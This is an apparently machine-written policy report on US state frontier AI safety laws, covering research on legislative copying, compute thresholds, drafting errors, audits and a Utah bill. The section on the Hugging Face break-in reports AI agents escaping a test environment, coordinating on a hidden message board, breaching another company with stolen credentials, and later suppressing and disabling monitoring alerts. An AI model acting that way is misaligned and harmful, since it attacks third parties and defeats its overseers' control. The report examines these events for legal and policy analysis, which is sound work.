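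Less professional legislatures copied more. The study measured professionalism with the Squire index described above and a second index by Bowen and Greene, then examined staff spending, session length and salary separately. The table gives the predicted difference between the states at the two extremes.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Predicted drop in similarity score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
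| Squire index | New Hampshire | California | 20.7 |
| Bowen and Greene index | New Hampshire | California | 14.0 |
| Staff spending per legislator | New Hampshire, $70,000 | California, $5,523,000 | 26.2 |
| Session days in two years | Wyoming, 40 | New York, 458 | 12.5 |
| Legislator's salary | New Mexico, $0 | California, $213,000 | 14.9 |

These are sizable differences, but they compare extremes. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread around the average, was 22 points, so the whole distance from New Hampshire to California on the Squire index is worth about one standard deviation. An increase of 0.1 on the index goes with a drop of about 3.5 points. Applied to the 2021 index scores, that would make a typical Utah law about 8 points closer to its source than one from Illinois. An extra $100,000 in staff spending per legislator goes with a drop of only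 about half a point. (The paper's prose says 4.8 points, but its regression results and the 26.2-point range both imply 0.48.)

Staff spending is the most likely cause, though Hansen and colleagues call the evidence for it suggestive. When they analyzed staff spending, session length and salary together, only staff spending still had a statistically significant effect. But their data violated an assumption of the two-stage method they used. When they switched to a method that doesn't need that assumption, the effect of staff spending shrank by almost half and was no longer significant. The effect of overall professionalism remained significant, though it was more than a third smaller.

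Other findings matter for any state that takes up frontier AI after the first three. Similarity was nine or ten points higher when an outside group had circulated a model bill. It also rose by nearly a point for each year after the first state acted, and states later in the order of adoption copied more as well. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as states experimenting at first and then settling on common language. Such convergence is reassuring if the early laws were good and somebody has corrected their mistakes, but later adopters would also converge on a bad definition if nobody had noticed the flaw.

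### ALEC's model bills

The best-documented source of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that brings state legislators together with companies. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) describes how legislators and company representatives approve draft bills on joint task forces, each covering an area such as taxes or criminal justice. ALEC's board then approves the drafts, and legislators introduce them in their home states. Legislators paid $50 a year to belong, while companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. ALEC's policy director said that outside sources, companies and lawyers wrote most of the bills.

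The group also answers members' research questions, sometimes within hours, and sends expert witnesses to hearings, services that a small legislature lacks. Gene Whisnant, a state representative in Oregon, called the group "a great resource" for a part-time legislator. His staff was his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week.

Hertel-Fernandez obtained an internal ALEC scorecard from 1995 that listed which states had enacted ALEC's bills that year. It recorded 231 enactments, with a median of three per state and a high of 21 in Virginia. He compared these counts with a survey in which legislators reported how they spent their time, and with measures of each legislature's resources.

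States enacted more ALEC bills where legislators had less time for policy. The model predicts 14 enactments in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy compared with campaigning and constituents' problems, and about two where they spent the most. More professional legislatures enacted fewer ALEC bills, but the difference depended heavily on the state's politics. The predicted gap between the most and least professional legislatures was 11 bills in the most conservative state and only three in the most liberal one, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Lack of staff seems to make legislators more willing to accept help from groups they already agree with.

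The scorecard also counts introduced and enacted bills separately. Legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills in California and 37 in New York, among the highest totals in the country, but both states ranked near the bottom for enactments. Illinois legislators introduced 52 and enacted 11. Large legislatures attract many ready-made bills, but some legislatures are much better than others at stopping or replacing them.

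Hertel-Fernandez found a similar pattern among 1,236 legislators in ten states, including Utah. ALEC bills made up a predicted 17% of the legislation sponsored by members with no committee leadership post, compared with 7% for members with three or more. Committee leaders usually have more staff and know their subject better. Patrick Hope, a Virginia delegate, said that even some of his progressive colleagues had introduced ALEC bills after hearing only one side.

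The study is limited to a single year, and its numbers come from ALEC, which had reasons to exaggerate its success. Hertel-Fernandez checked the claims for the ten states and matched nearly all of them to real laws. He found no group on the left of similar size and method to compare with ALEC, so the results show that ALEC benefited from weak legislatures, but not whether a well-funded safety or consumer group would benefit just as much. The findings are also correlations, as in most of this research.

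In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin extended the work to 1995 through 2013. They gathered nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals and trained a program to recognize state bills that shared their ideas or wording. They estimated that legislators introduced 10,370 bills derived from the proposals and enacted 1,573. Legislatures with part-time members, few staff and short sessions were again more likely to introduce and enact such bills.

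Those totals are about 0.8% of all bills introduced and 0.7% of all bills enacted, so ALEC's bills passed at about the same rate as other bills, or slightly less often. The figures don't support the idea that lobbyists' templates make up a large part of state law, though a few hundred laws on energy or health care can still matter a great deal to the companies concerned. Route Fifty, a news site that covers state and local government, reports that USA Today and two partner organizations found more in 2019, when they counted model bills from all sources. They found 10,000 bills copied from model legislation over eight years, of which 2,100 became law.

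Other researchers have found model bills even less important. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) compared more than 2,400 state bills challenging national policies with more than 1,000 model bills. Legislators wrote their own text or borrowed from another state more often than they used a model bill. Jansa and Garrett's article acknowledges that Kroeger found legislators with more experience and resources introduced more ALEC bills, not fewer. The studies may disagree partly because they count different things, since introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one.

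### Are complex policies different?

Hansen and Jansa (2020), in *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures*, give a reason to doubt that a small legislature would copy a frontier AI law more or less whole, as the evidence so far suggests it would. They expanded the earlier research to 18 policies and found that states of all kinds rewrote complex policies more than simple ones. Legislatures with more resources still rewrote more on average, as in the earlier study, but on complex policies those with few resources rewrote about as much as the rest.

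Frontier AI laws are complex, so by this finding Utah or Montana might adapt one as thoroughly as Illinois would. A legislature short of staff may save its effort for the bills that need it and copy the simple ones, where copying does little harm. Complex laws may also need more changes when another state borrows them, because they refer to agencies, funds and existing chapters of the code that have different names there.

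Those policies, though, were probably not complex in the way that matters here. Hansen and Jansa used text analysis tools to measure complexity from the wording of the bills. A law on insurance renewals can be very hard to read without containing any science, while "10^26 operations" is short and easy to copy but takes specialist knowledge to judge. The 12 policies in the earlier study give some idea of the subjects this research usually covers. Electronic waste is probably the closest to AI, because the drafter has to define which devices the law covers. But legislators already know what a television is, and hardly any could say whether fine-tuning should count towards training compute.

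Rewriting a technical definition could easily make it worse if the legislature has no access to people who understand model training. For example, an editor who cut the reference to reinforcement learning as clutter would lower the similarity score but open a loophole. Hansen and Jansa's result could be bad news for the technical parts of a frontier AI law, since it would mean that the legislatures with the least expertise change the text as much as any others. Their data show that small legislatures do work on complex bills, but don't measure whether that work improves them.

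### Do copied laws work less well?

Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell Jr. studied how copying relates to a law's results. According to Route Fifty, they chose three policies that nearly every state had adopted: laws against bullying in schools, bans on youth vaping, and a model law to encourage organ donor registration. They measured how much of each state's law came from other states, then compared this with Centers for Disease Control and Prevention surveys on bullying and vaping, and with registration figures from Donate Life America, an organ donation group.

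Copied laws did about 12% worse on their goals than customized ones. Jansa stressed that a copied law was still better than no law. He suggested that copying cuts short the negotiation in which schools, businesses and agencies point out problems and commit to making the law work. The study did not test that explanation.

It also doesn't establish whether copying caused the difference. States that copy a lot tend to have less money for legislative staff, and they may also have less for the agencies that carry out the laws. A state with an overstretched education department could get poor results from a bullying law even if the wording is original. Three policies are also a very small sample to generalize from, and all three depend on local people: teachers who deal with bullies, shopkeepers who check ages, and clerks who ask about organ donation.

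A frontier AI law mostly imposes duties on a handful of companies, few of which are in the copying state. The commitment of local schools and shops therefore matters much less, and the loss from copying may be smaller than 12%. But nobody will be able to measure that loss in the same way. Every school year provides new data on bullying, while the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address are so rare that a useless law and an excellent one could have the same record for years.

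Single errors are easier to trace. In 2014 Governor Jay Nixon of Missouri vetoed a bill requiring background checks for people who helped others sign up for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The bill cited the wrong federal statute, and Hansen and colleagues report that Missouri's legislators had copied the mistake from an ALEC model bill. A wrong citation is about the easiest legal error to find, because anyone can look up the statute, yet this one got through both chambers before the veto stopped the bill. An outdated definition of training compute would be much harder to spot, because it would look normal to a lawyer.

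Provisions that are sound separately can also cause trouble when they are copied into the same law. Indiana's Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 2015 combined a provision that South Carolina had passed with another from Texas. One treated corporations as people, and the other allowed religious freedom as a defense in cases that did not involve the government. Together they gave businesses room to discriminate against gay and transgender customers, and the legislature soon had to amend the act. A state that took its definitions from one frontier AI law and its audit rules from another would run a similar risk, especially if the two laws used a term such as "critical safety incident" differently.

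### When copying is a good idea

Calling copied bills "plagiarism" understates the case for copying. Nobody expects a statute to be original, and if a text has been in force elsewhere, judges, companies and officials there have already looked for its weaknesses.

Legislators seem to borrow more from laws that courts have upheld. Hinkle (2016), in an article for the London School of Economics, reported that new state laws generally borrowed about 3% of their text from an earlier state's law. This rose to 7% if the Supreme Court had upheld the earlier law, and to 21.1% if the federal appeals court for the borrowing state's region had done so. That appeals court's approval matters most because its rulings bind every state in the region. However, courts decide whether a law is constitutional, and a constitutional compute threshold can still miss the most dangerous models.

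Uniformity is another advantage. The Uniform Law Commission, a nonpartisan group of lawyers, writes model laws so that states will have the same ones. Its model law on electronic transactions, which among other things makes electronic signatures valid, would be much less useful if each state had improved it differently. The Star Tribune reported that Melissa Hortman, then speaker of the Minnesota House, spent a week at the commission's annual meeting. She said that model bills weren't necessarily a problem and that Minnesota should borrow other states' smart solutions. Frontier developers offer the same AI models across the country, so identical definitions and deadlines would save them work without making anyone less safe. Identical rules would also let regulators in different states compare the reports they receive.

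Drafting from scratch is also risky. A Utah bill gets a few minutes of floor time in each chamber, and new technical language written under those conditions would probably contain more mistakes than California's. Copied text also tends to come from states with more resources. Research by Bruce Desmarais of Penn State, who also worked on the text-alignment study, found that states that spend heavily on their legislatures had more influence on policy elsewhere (described in Connelly, 2018, *States that heavily invest in legislature more influential in public policy*).

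A legislator drafting a frontier AI bill is better off copying a definition of training compute word for word if specialists have checked it, because the term means the same thing in Utah as in California. But enforcement provisions have to fit the state's own agencies, courts and budget.

The source of the copied text also matters. California's law was shaped by a veto, an expert report and public debate, and a state that copies it gets some of the benefit of all three. A text written by one company or advocacy group may be just as competent, but people with opposing interests may not have reviewed it. With text-reuse software, a committee researcher could compare a bill with known model bills in an afternoon, so members would at least know whose draft they were voting on.

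Copying works worst when the original changes. A compute threshold that made sense in 2025 may be out of date by the time a fourth or fifth state adopts it, and the state that wrote it may have already amended its own law. Small legislatures seem to be poor at following these changes. The Batten School's *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures* describes research showing that states are much more likely to abandon a policy after similar ones have failed elsewhere, but only if they have highly professional legislatures. Less professional legislatures, which are the most likely to copy a law, are therefore the least likely to notice when it goes wrong.

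If many states copy the same definition, an error in it also becomes hard to fix. Each legislature has to pass its own correction, and legislatures that meet every other year could leave the faulty version in force for up to two years after California corrects the original.

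## The California, New York and Illinois laws, tested for technical soundness

The three frontier AI laws share largely the same text. California passed it first, New York replaced most of its RAISE Act with California's text, and Illinois enacted a longer version. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, refers to a shared "core regulatory template." A mistake in California's wording therefore usually appears in all three laws.

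### Shared text and local changes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large frontier developer must cover in its safety framework. They include how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The New York and Illinois laws list the same ten topics in the same order and nearly the same words. Their definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident, frontier model and large frontier developer also match California's almost exactly.

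Even minor rules carried over. In all three states, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Without that rule, a small incident could count as a billion-dollar catastrophe just because share prices fell.

The states differ more in how they run the law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
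| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
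| Public list of large frontier developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fees on large frontier developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |

Some small differences in wording could matter. California and Illinois require a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A paragraph that only states good intentions about protecting model weights would probably satisfy California, but a New York regulator could reject it.

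The public lists in New York and Illinois improve on California's law. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state until it has filed a statement naming its main owners and contacts. Each state publishes the names of the companies that have filed. This partly solves the problem of "null compliance", because a journalist or competitor can see that a company is missing from the list and ask why.

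Smaller frontier developers, like large ones, must report critical safety incidents, publish basic information about new models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers, as did the Illinois clause when the bill left its first chamber. A smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it, though an attorney general might find another law to use.

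Few companies with less than $500 million in revenue can afford to train a frontier model, but a start-up could do it with investors' money before it has much to sell. Revenue is easy to measure but a poor guide to whether a company can pay for a safety team. The fines are small for the companies they do reach, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue.

### Working out the compute threshold

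McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the figure of 10^26 operations in California's law to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report models trained with that much computing.

Engineers usually estimate the computing for a model's first stage of training with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

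Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10^26? |
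|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 200 billion | 30 trillion | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |

The smaller model would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Companies find the threshold easy to apply because they choose the model's size and the number of training tokens in advance.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion at a time would need 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, about a seventeenth of the threshold. A legislator therefore can't tell from the total parameter count alone whether the law covers a model.

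The computing used in later stages of training is also harder to add up. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate thousands of attempted answers before the developer adjusts it. The statutes count computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes generating those attempts, but they have no rule on abandoned training runs or preliminary experiments. The accounting method could decide whether the law applies to a model that its developer puts at 9 × 10^25 operations, though it makes no difference for one at 3 × 10^26.

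Illinois also made one definition less clear by shortening it. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, so a hospital that fine-tunes another company's frontier model on its medical records is clearly outside the law. Illinois's shorter definition refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. A court would probably exempt the hospital there too, but a lawyer could argue otherwise.

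### What the threshold misses

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one. If the 200-billion-parameter model in the table were trained on the trillion-parameter model's answers, it might pick up much of the larger model's skill in, say, finding software vulnerabilities, while its own training compute stayed at 3.6 × 10^25. The statutes count modifications that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but a newly trained small model isn't obviously a modification of the large one.

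Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* explains that New York's original act defined a frontier model in two alternative ways, one using the 10^26 threshold and the other covering distilled models. The March 2026 amendment dropped the clause on distilled models and adopted California's definition.

The amendment also removed a cost test. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the law originally covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Removing the cost test improved the law, because computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or $139 million. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the same training would cost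 $69 million, and the original law would no longer cover the model, although it would be just as capable. Costs are also harder to check than operations, since a company that owns its chips has to decide how much of their price to assign to each model.

One amendment made the definition more measurable and narrowed its coverage. Both changes brought New York into line with California, which seems a more likely reason for them than any technical judgment about distillation.

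The threshold also leaves out the computing used to run a model after training, a shortcoming that California's working group had pointed out. A thousand cooperating agents running on a model just below the threshold could be more dangerous than a single copy of a model just above it.

Defenders of the threshold can accept these points and still want to keep it. According to its findings, SB 53 is meant to track the most advanced systems and alert the public to their risks without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A distilled model is usually less capable than the model it learned from, so the frontier developer should encounter a dangerous ability first and have to assess it. That would give the state some warning before cheaper models acquire the same ability.

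This is a good argument for using the threshold as an early warning. It is a weaker argument for excluding distilled models altogether, because a warning places no obligation on the company that copies the ability. New York's original second way to qualify would have kept the simple numerical threshold and closed the most obvious gap. But it would have been harder to verify, since outsiders often can't tell whose answers a model was trained on.

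### Frameworks and model reports

The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, according to SB 53's findings, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law's most important addition is the duty to follow the framework, which makes it illegal for a company to break its own safety promises.

The frameworks' coverage is good. They must address models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, so the duty can start before a product goes on sale. The frameworks are weaker on measurement because companies set their own danger thresholds. Two companies could test the same model and reach different conclusions while both followed the law.

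A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expected to miss a commitment could therefore lawfully weaken it first. A cautious legal department also has a reason to prefer vague commitments, because precise ones are easier to break. New York's requirement of detail is the only provision in the three laws that clearly encourages precision.

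The reports required for new models are much more useful when they come from large frontier developers than from smaller ones. A smaller developer has to publish its website address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use, none of which concerns danger. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

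Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims." The format would help researchers collect and compare what companies publish, but not check whether it is true. To check a claim that a model doesn't help people make a biological weapon, an outsider needs access to the model or at least to the test results.

A company must publish a report only when it deploys a model, so it can use a powerful one internally for months without publishing anything. It must still send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. In California the company may set a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the state's office has to agree to one.

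### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, used stolen credentials and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

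METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A coalition of state attorneys general alleged a breach lasting several days, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

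Only California's law was in force at the time. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its start date as January 1, 2026. The three statutes define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, so the answer would have been the same under the New York and Illinois laws. The table assumes the agents ran on a frontier model, which is very likely.

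| Type of critical safety incident | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No known injuries | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no known loss near $1 billion or 50 casualties | Probably not |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injuries | No |
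| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents escaped their test environment and coordinated without permission | Arguable |

The duty to report thus depends mainly on whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. When they used stolen credentials, they deceived Hugging Face, whose servers accepted the credentials, rather than OpenAI. Escaping from a test environment through a technical flaw gets around the developer's controls but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. The secret message board looks more like deception, if the agents were trying to hide it from OpenAI.

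OpenAI might also rely on the exception for tests designed to elicit deception, since the agents were being evaluated. But this evaluation tested hacking skills, so the exception shouldn't apply unless the evaluation was also meant to reveal whether the agents would deceive OpenAI. However, the statutes have no explicit rule for a test of one dangerous behavior that brings out another.

A lawyer could therefore have told OpenAI in good faith that it had no duty to report the break-in. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the break-in involved both. Yet a developer need not report either until the harm is enormous, somebody gets hurt or the model has been deceptive. This leaves out most near misses, which is a serious gap because they are among the most useful things a safety regulator can learn about.

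A legislature could fix this with a short amendment adding a fifth type of incident, in which a frontier model gains unauthorized access to a computer system outside its developer's control, whether or not anyone is harmed. Unauthorized access would also be easier to measure than deception, because investigators can tell from computer logs whether a model entered a system, while deception involves some judgment about what the model was trying to do.

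A less dramatic discovery fits the existing definition better. Boone reports that, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI disclosed in early October that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Suppressing an alert is much closer to deceiving the developer, and the exception for tests would not apply to agents doing ordinary work. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the behavior showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the statutes give no way to measure.

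The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report in either case. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined information, starting in January 2027. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a report may describe an unfixed vulnerability. But secrecy also means outsiders can't tell a company that reported an incident from one that decided the definition didn't apply.

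### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Boone describes two main claims, neither under SB 53. The first is that OpenAI is a public nuisance under state law because it endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The second is that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

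OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the break-in and to its stronger safeguards.

Two provisions of SB 53 might fit these facts. One prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and the other penalizes a large frontier developer that doesn't follow its own framework. But an attorney general might prefer other laws because, according to AGORA's copy of the act, SB 53 provides only a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each of these violations. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the ones he considers risky. The act also leaves duties under other laws intact, so he could use those laws instead.

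In its suit over the first major case of a frontier model attacking another company, the state relied on much older and more general law than SB 53. SB 53 could still be useful, because the state could use what companies publish under it as evidence. Bonta also complained that OpenAI's "lack of transparency" had hidden the full extent of its violations, although SB 53, which was written to make frontier developers transparent, had been in effect for more than ten months.

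### What the Illinois audit checks

From 2028, the Illinois act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with Section 10, which covers the framework, the model reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on misleading statements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes these as "safety audits of frontier AI models", which suggests a broader test of whether the models are safe.

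Section 10 also requires a company to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to check that too. If a company promises in its framework that an outside group will test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, the auditor can ask for the contracts and the test results. This makes compliance much easier to verify under the Illinois law than under the other two, where the state would have to learn of a broken promise from a whistleblower, a journalist or the company.

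The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good. A company that carefully follows a weak framework should pass, while one that imperfectly follows an ambitious framework may not. The audit could therefore add to the pressure on companies to promise less. An auditor would review how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must cover this. The duty to report incidents to the state is in Section 15, outside the audit, so the auditor wouldn't necessarily check whether the company met it.

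The auditor has fairly good access. It may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the company may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The final report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

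Even on request, the Illinois agency and attorney general are also entitled under the audit provision only to a redacted copy of the audit report. The company may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, which could include the parts a regulator most needs. Another section protects unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, although the act gives the state no clear way to obtain one.

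It is also uncertain who will do this work and by what standards. The act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", an accounting term for detailed rules that the profession has built up over decades. Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI safety. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, lets auditors certify how an organization manages its AI systems in general, but it has no agreed tests for catastrophic risk.

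Auditors need no license, but they must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Groups like METR have such people, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that outsiders can examine a developer's systems in depth. But checking a company's compliance every year is a different task from investigating one incident, and accounting firms that are used to compliance work have little experience with frontier models. The best audits may come from partnerships between groups like METR and accounting firms.

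An auditor and a developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing, so an auditor that wants to be rehired next year has some reason to be lenient.

California's legislators expected a shortage of auditors. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California then dropped the requirement, and Illinois set its own for 2028. A legal requirement may itself create demand for auditors, since few people will start a business selling audits that nobody has to buy. The first audits will probably vary in quality, and Illinois could have reduced the variation by naming a body to write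 the missing standards.

### Errors in the drafting

The laws also contain ordinary mistakes, some of which show how one state copied from another. California's transparency section requires developers to send the state their summaries of internal risk, and its confidentiality clause correctly cites that section. New York moved the duty to its reporting section, 1422, but its confidentiality clause still cites the transparency section, 1421. Someone apparently rearranged the copied text and missed a reference. A court might well treat this as a clerical error, but until one does, a company can't be sure that its most sensitive summaries are exempt from public records requests.

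New York also fines anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement. The act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "large frontier model". California has no such provision, so the mistake seems to have originated in New York. The same undefined phrase then appeared in Illinois's bill as passed by its first chamber, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly.

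Illinois added some drafting errors of its own. Its public records exemption for whistleblowers' reports cites Section 30, but in the first chamber's version the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20, and Section 30 deals with duties under other laws. The deadlines are also in the wrong order. The act takes effect in January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Large frontier developers must then summarize the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, but Illinois doesn't require them to have a framework until 2028. This should cause little trouble in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have one.

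A patient drafting lawyer with a list of cross-references could catch all of these errors without understanding AI, in Utah as easily as in New York. They survived in legislatures with more than a thousand staff, which suggests that a large staff doesn't guarantee careful proofreading, especially when a bill arrives late or changes after negotiation. The gap in the definition of a critical safety incident is a different kind of mistake, because noticing it in advance required imagining a model that escapes from a test and attacks another company without hurting anyone.

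### Are the laws too weak?

In AEI's report, John Bailey supports the general approach, arguing that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments and is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The frameworks are the best evidence for this view, because a duty to publish and follow one still works when safety tests change, while a statute that prescribed particular tests in 2025 would probably need rewriting already.

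Critics think the states settled for too little. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to the vetoed SB 1047. The final act also dropped some measures from the earlier draft of SB 53. Besides the audits, the committee's amendments would have made companies disclose whether they could shut down a model during a critical incident, and would have set the revenue threshold for a large developer at $100 million instead of $500 million.

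New York's amendment also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, leaving them at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each one after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Fines and revenue thresholds are political choices more than technical ones, but by dropping the shutdown disclosure, the state lost some information that companies could easily have provided.

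Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship. It found only partial or vague alignment, and described the law as foundational but limited. That standard is demanding for a law this narrow, since SB 53 was not meant to regulate companies' data stewardship in general. The law's supporters face a harder question, also raised in the analysis, of whether disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk at all.

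Disclosure works only if someone acts on the information, and none of the three statutes lets an agency block a model's release because the company's own published assessment looks alarming. That objection does not necessarily defeat AEI's argument that disclosure is the right place to start. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with that argument, because a transparency law should at least require a company to tell the state when its model has attacked someone else's computers.

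## What part-time and hybrid legislatures have done with AI bills

In early 2026, legislators in at least six more states were considering bills on catastrophic risks from AI models. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* lists Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Of these, NCSL classifies only Utah's legislature as part-time. Utah's bill, Doug Fiefia's HB 286, is therefore the closest thing to a direct test of whether a part-time legislature can write a sound frontier AI law. The bill failed, but its text and its opponents' objections are on record.

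The rest of the evidence comes from hybrid legislatures and is mostly about other uses of AI. Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 and spent the next two years trying to fix it.

### What Utah borrowed and added

Most of HB 286 follows California's SB 53. The committee's version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, and puts nearly all the duties on large frontier developers. These developers would have had to publish and follow a "public safety plan" on the same ten topics as a California safety framework, and summarize their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers by letting an employee fired for reporting a danger sue for reinstatement and twice the lost pay.

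The main addition was a child protection plan for large frontier developers that run a chatbot that has at least a million monthly users and that minors are likely to use. These companies would have had to explain how they assess and reduce risks to children, and tell the state when the chatbot harmed a child.

The addition suited Utah's politics, but Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found similar requirements in bills from Illinois, Nebraska and Tennessee. A drafting error also suggests a shared template. In the Utah Legislature's first version of HB 286, two whistleblower clauses cite a part called "Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection", but no part has that name. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), from the same year, would create an act with nearly the same name, the "Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act." The committee's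 version of HB 286 corrects the name.

Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* describes "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups" on the bill. The bill was more than a copy of California's law, whoever wrote its template.

| | California's SB 53 | Utah's HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights | Reportable if it results in death or injury | Always reportable |
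| Loss of control of a frontier model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Also reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| Child protection plan | No | Yes |
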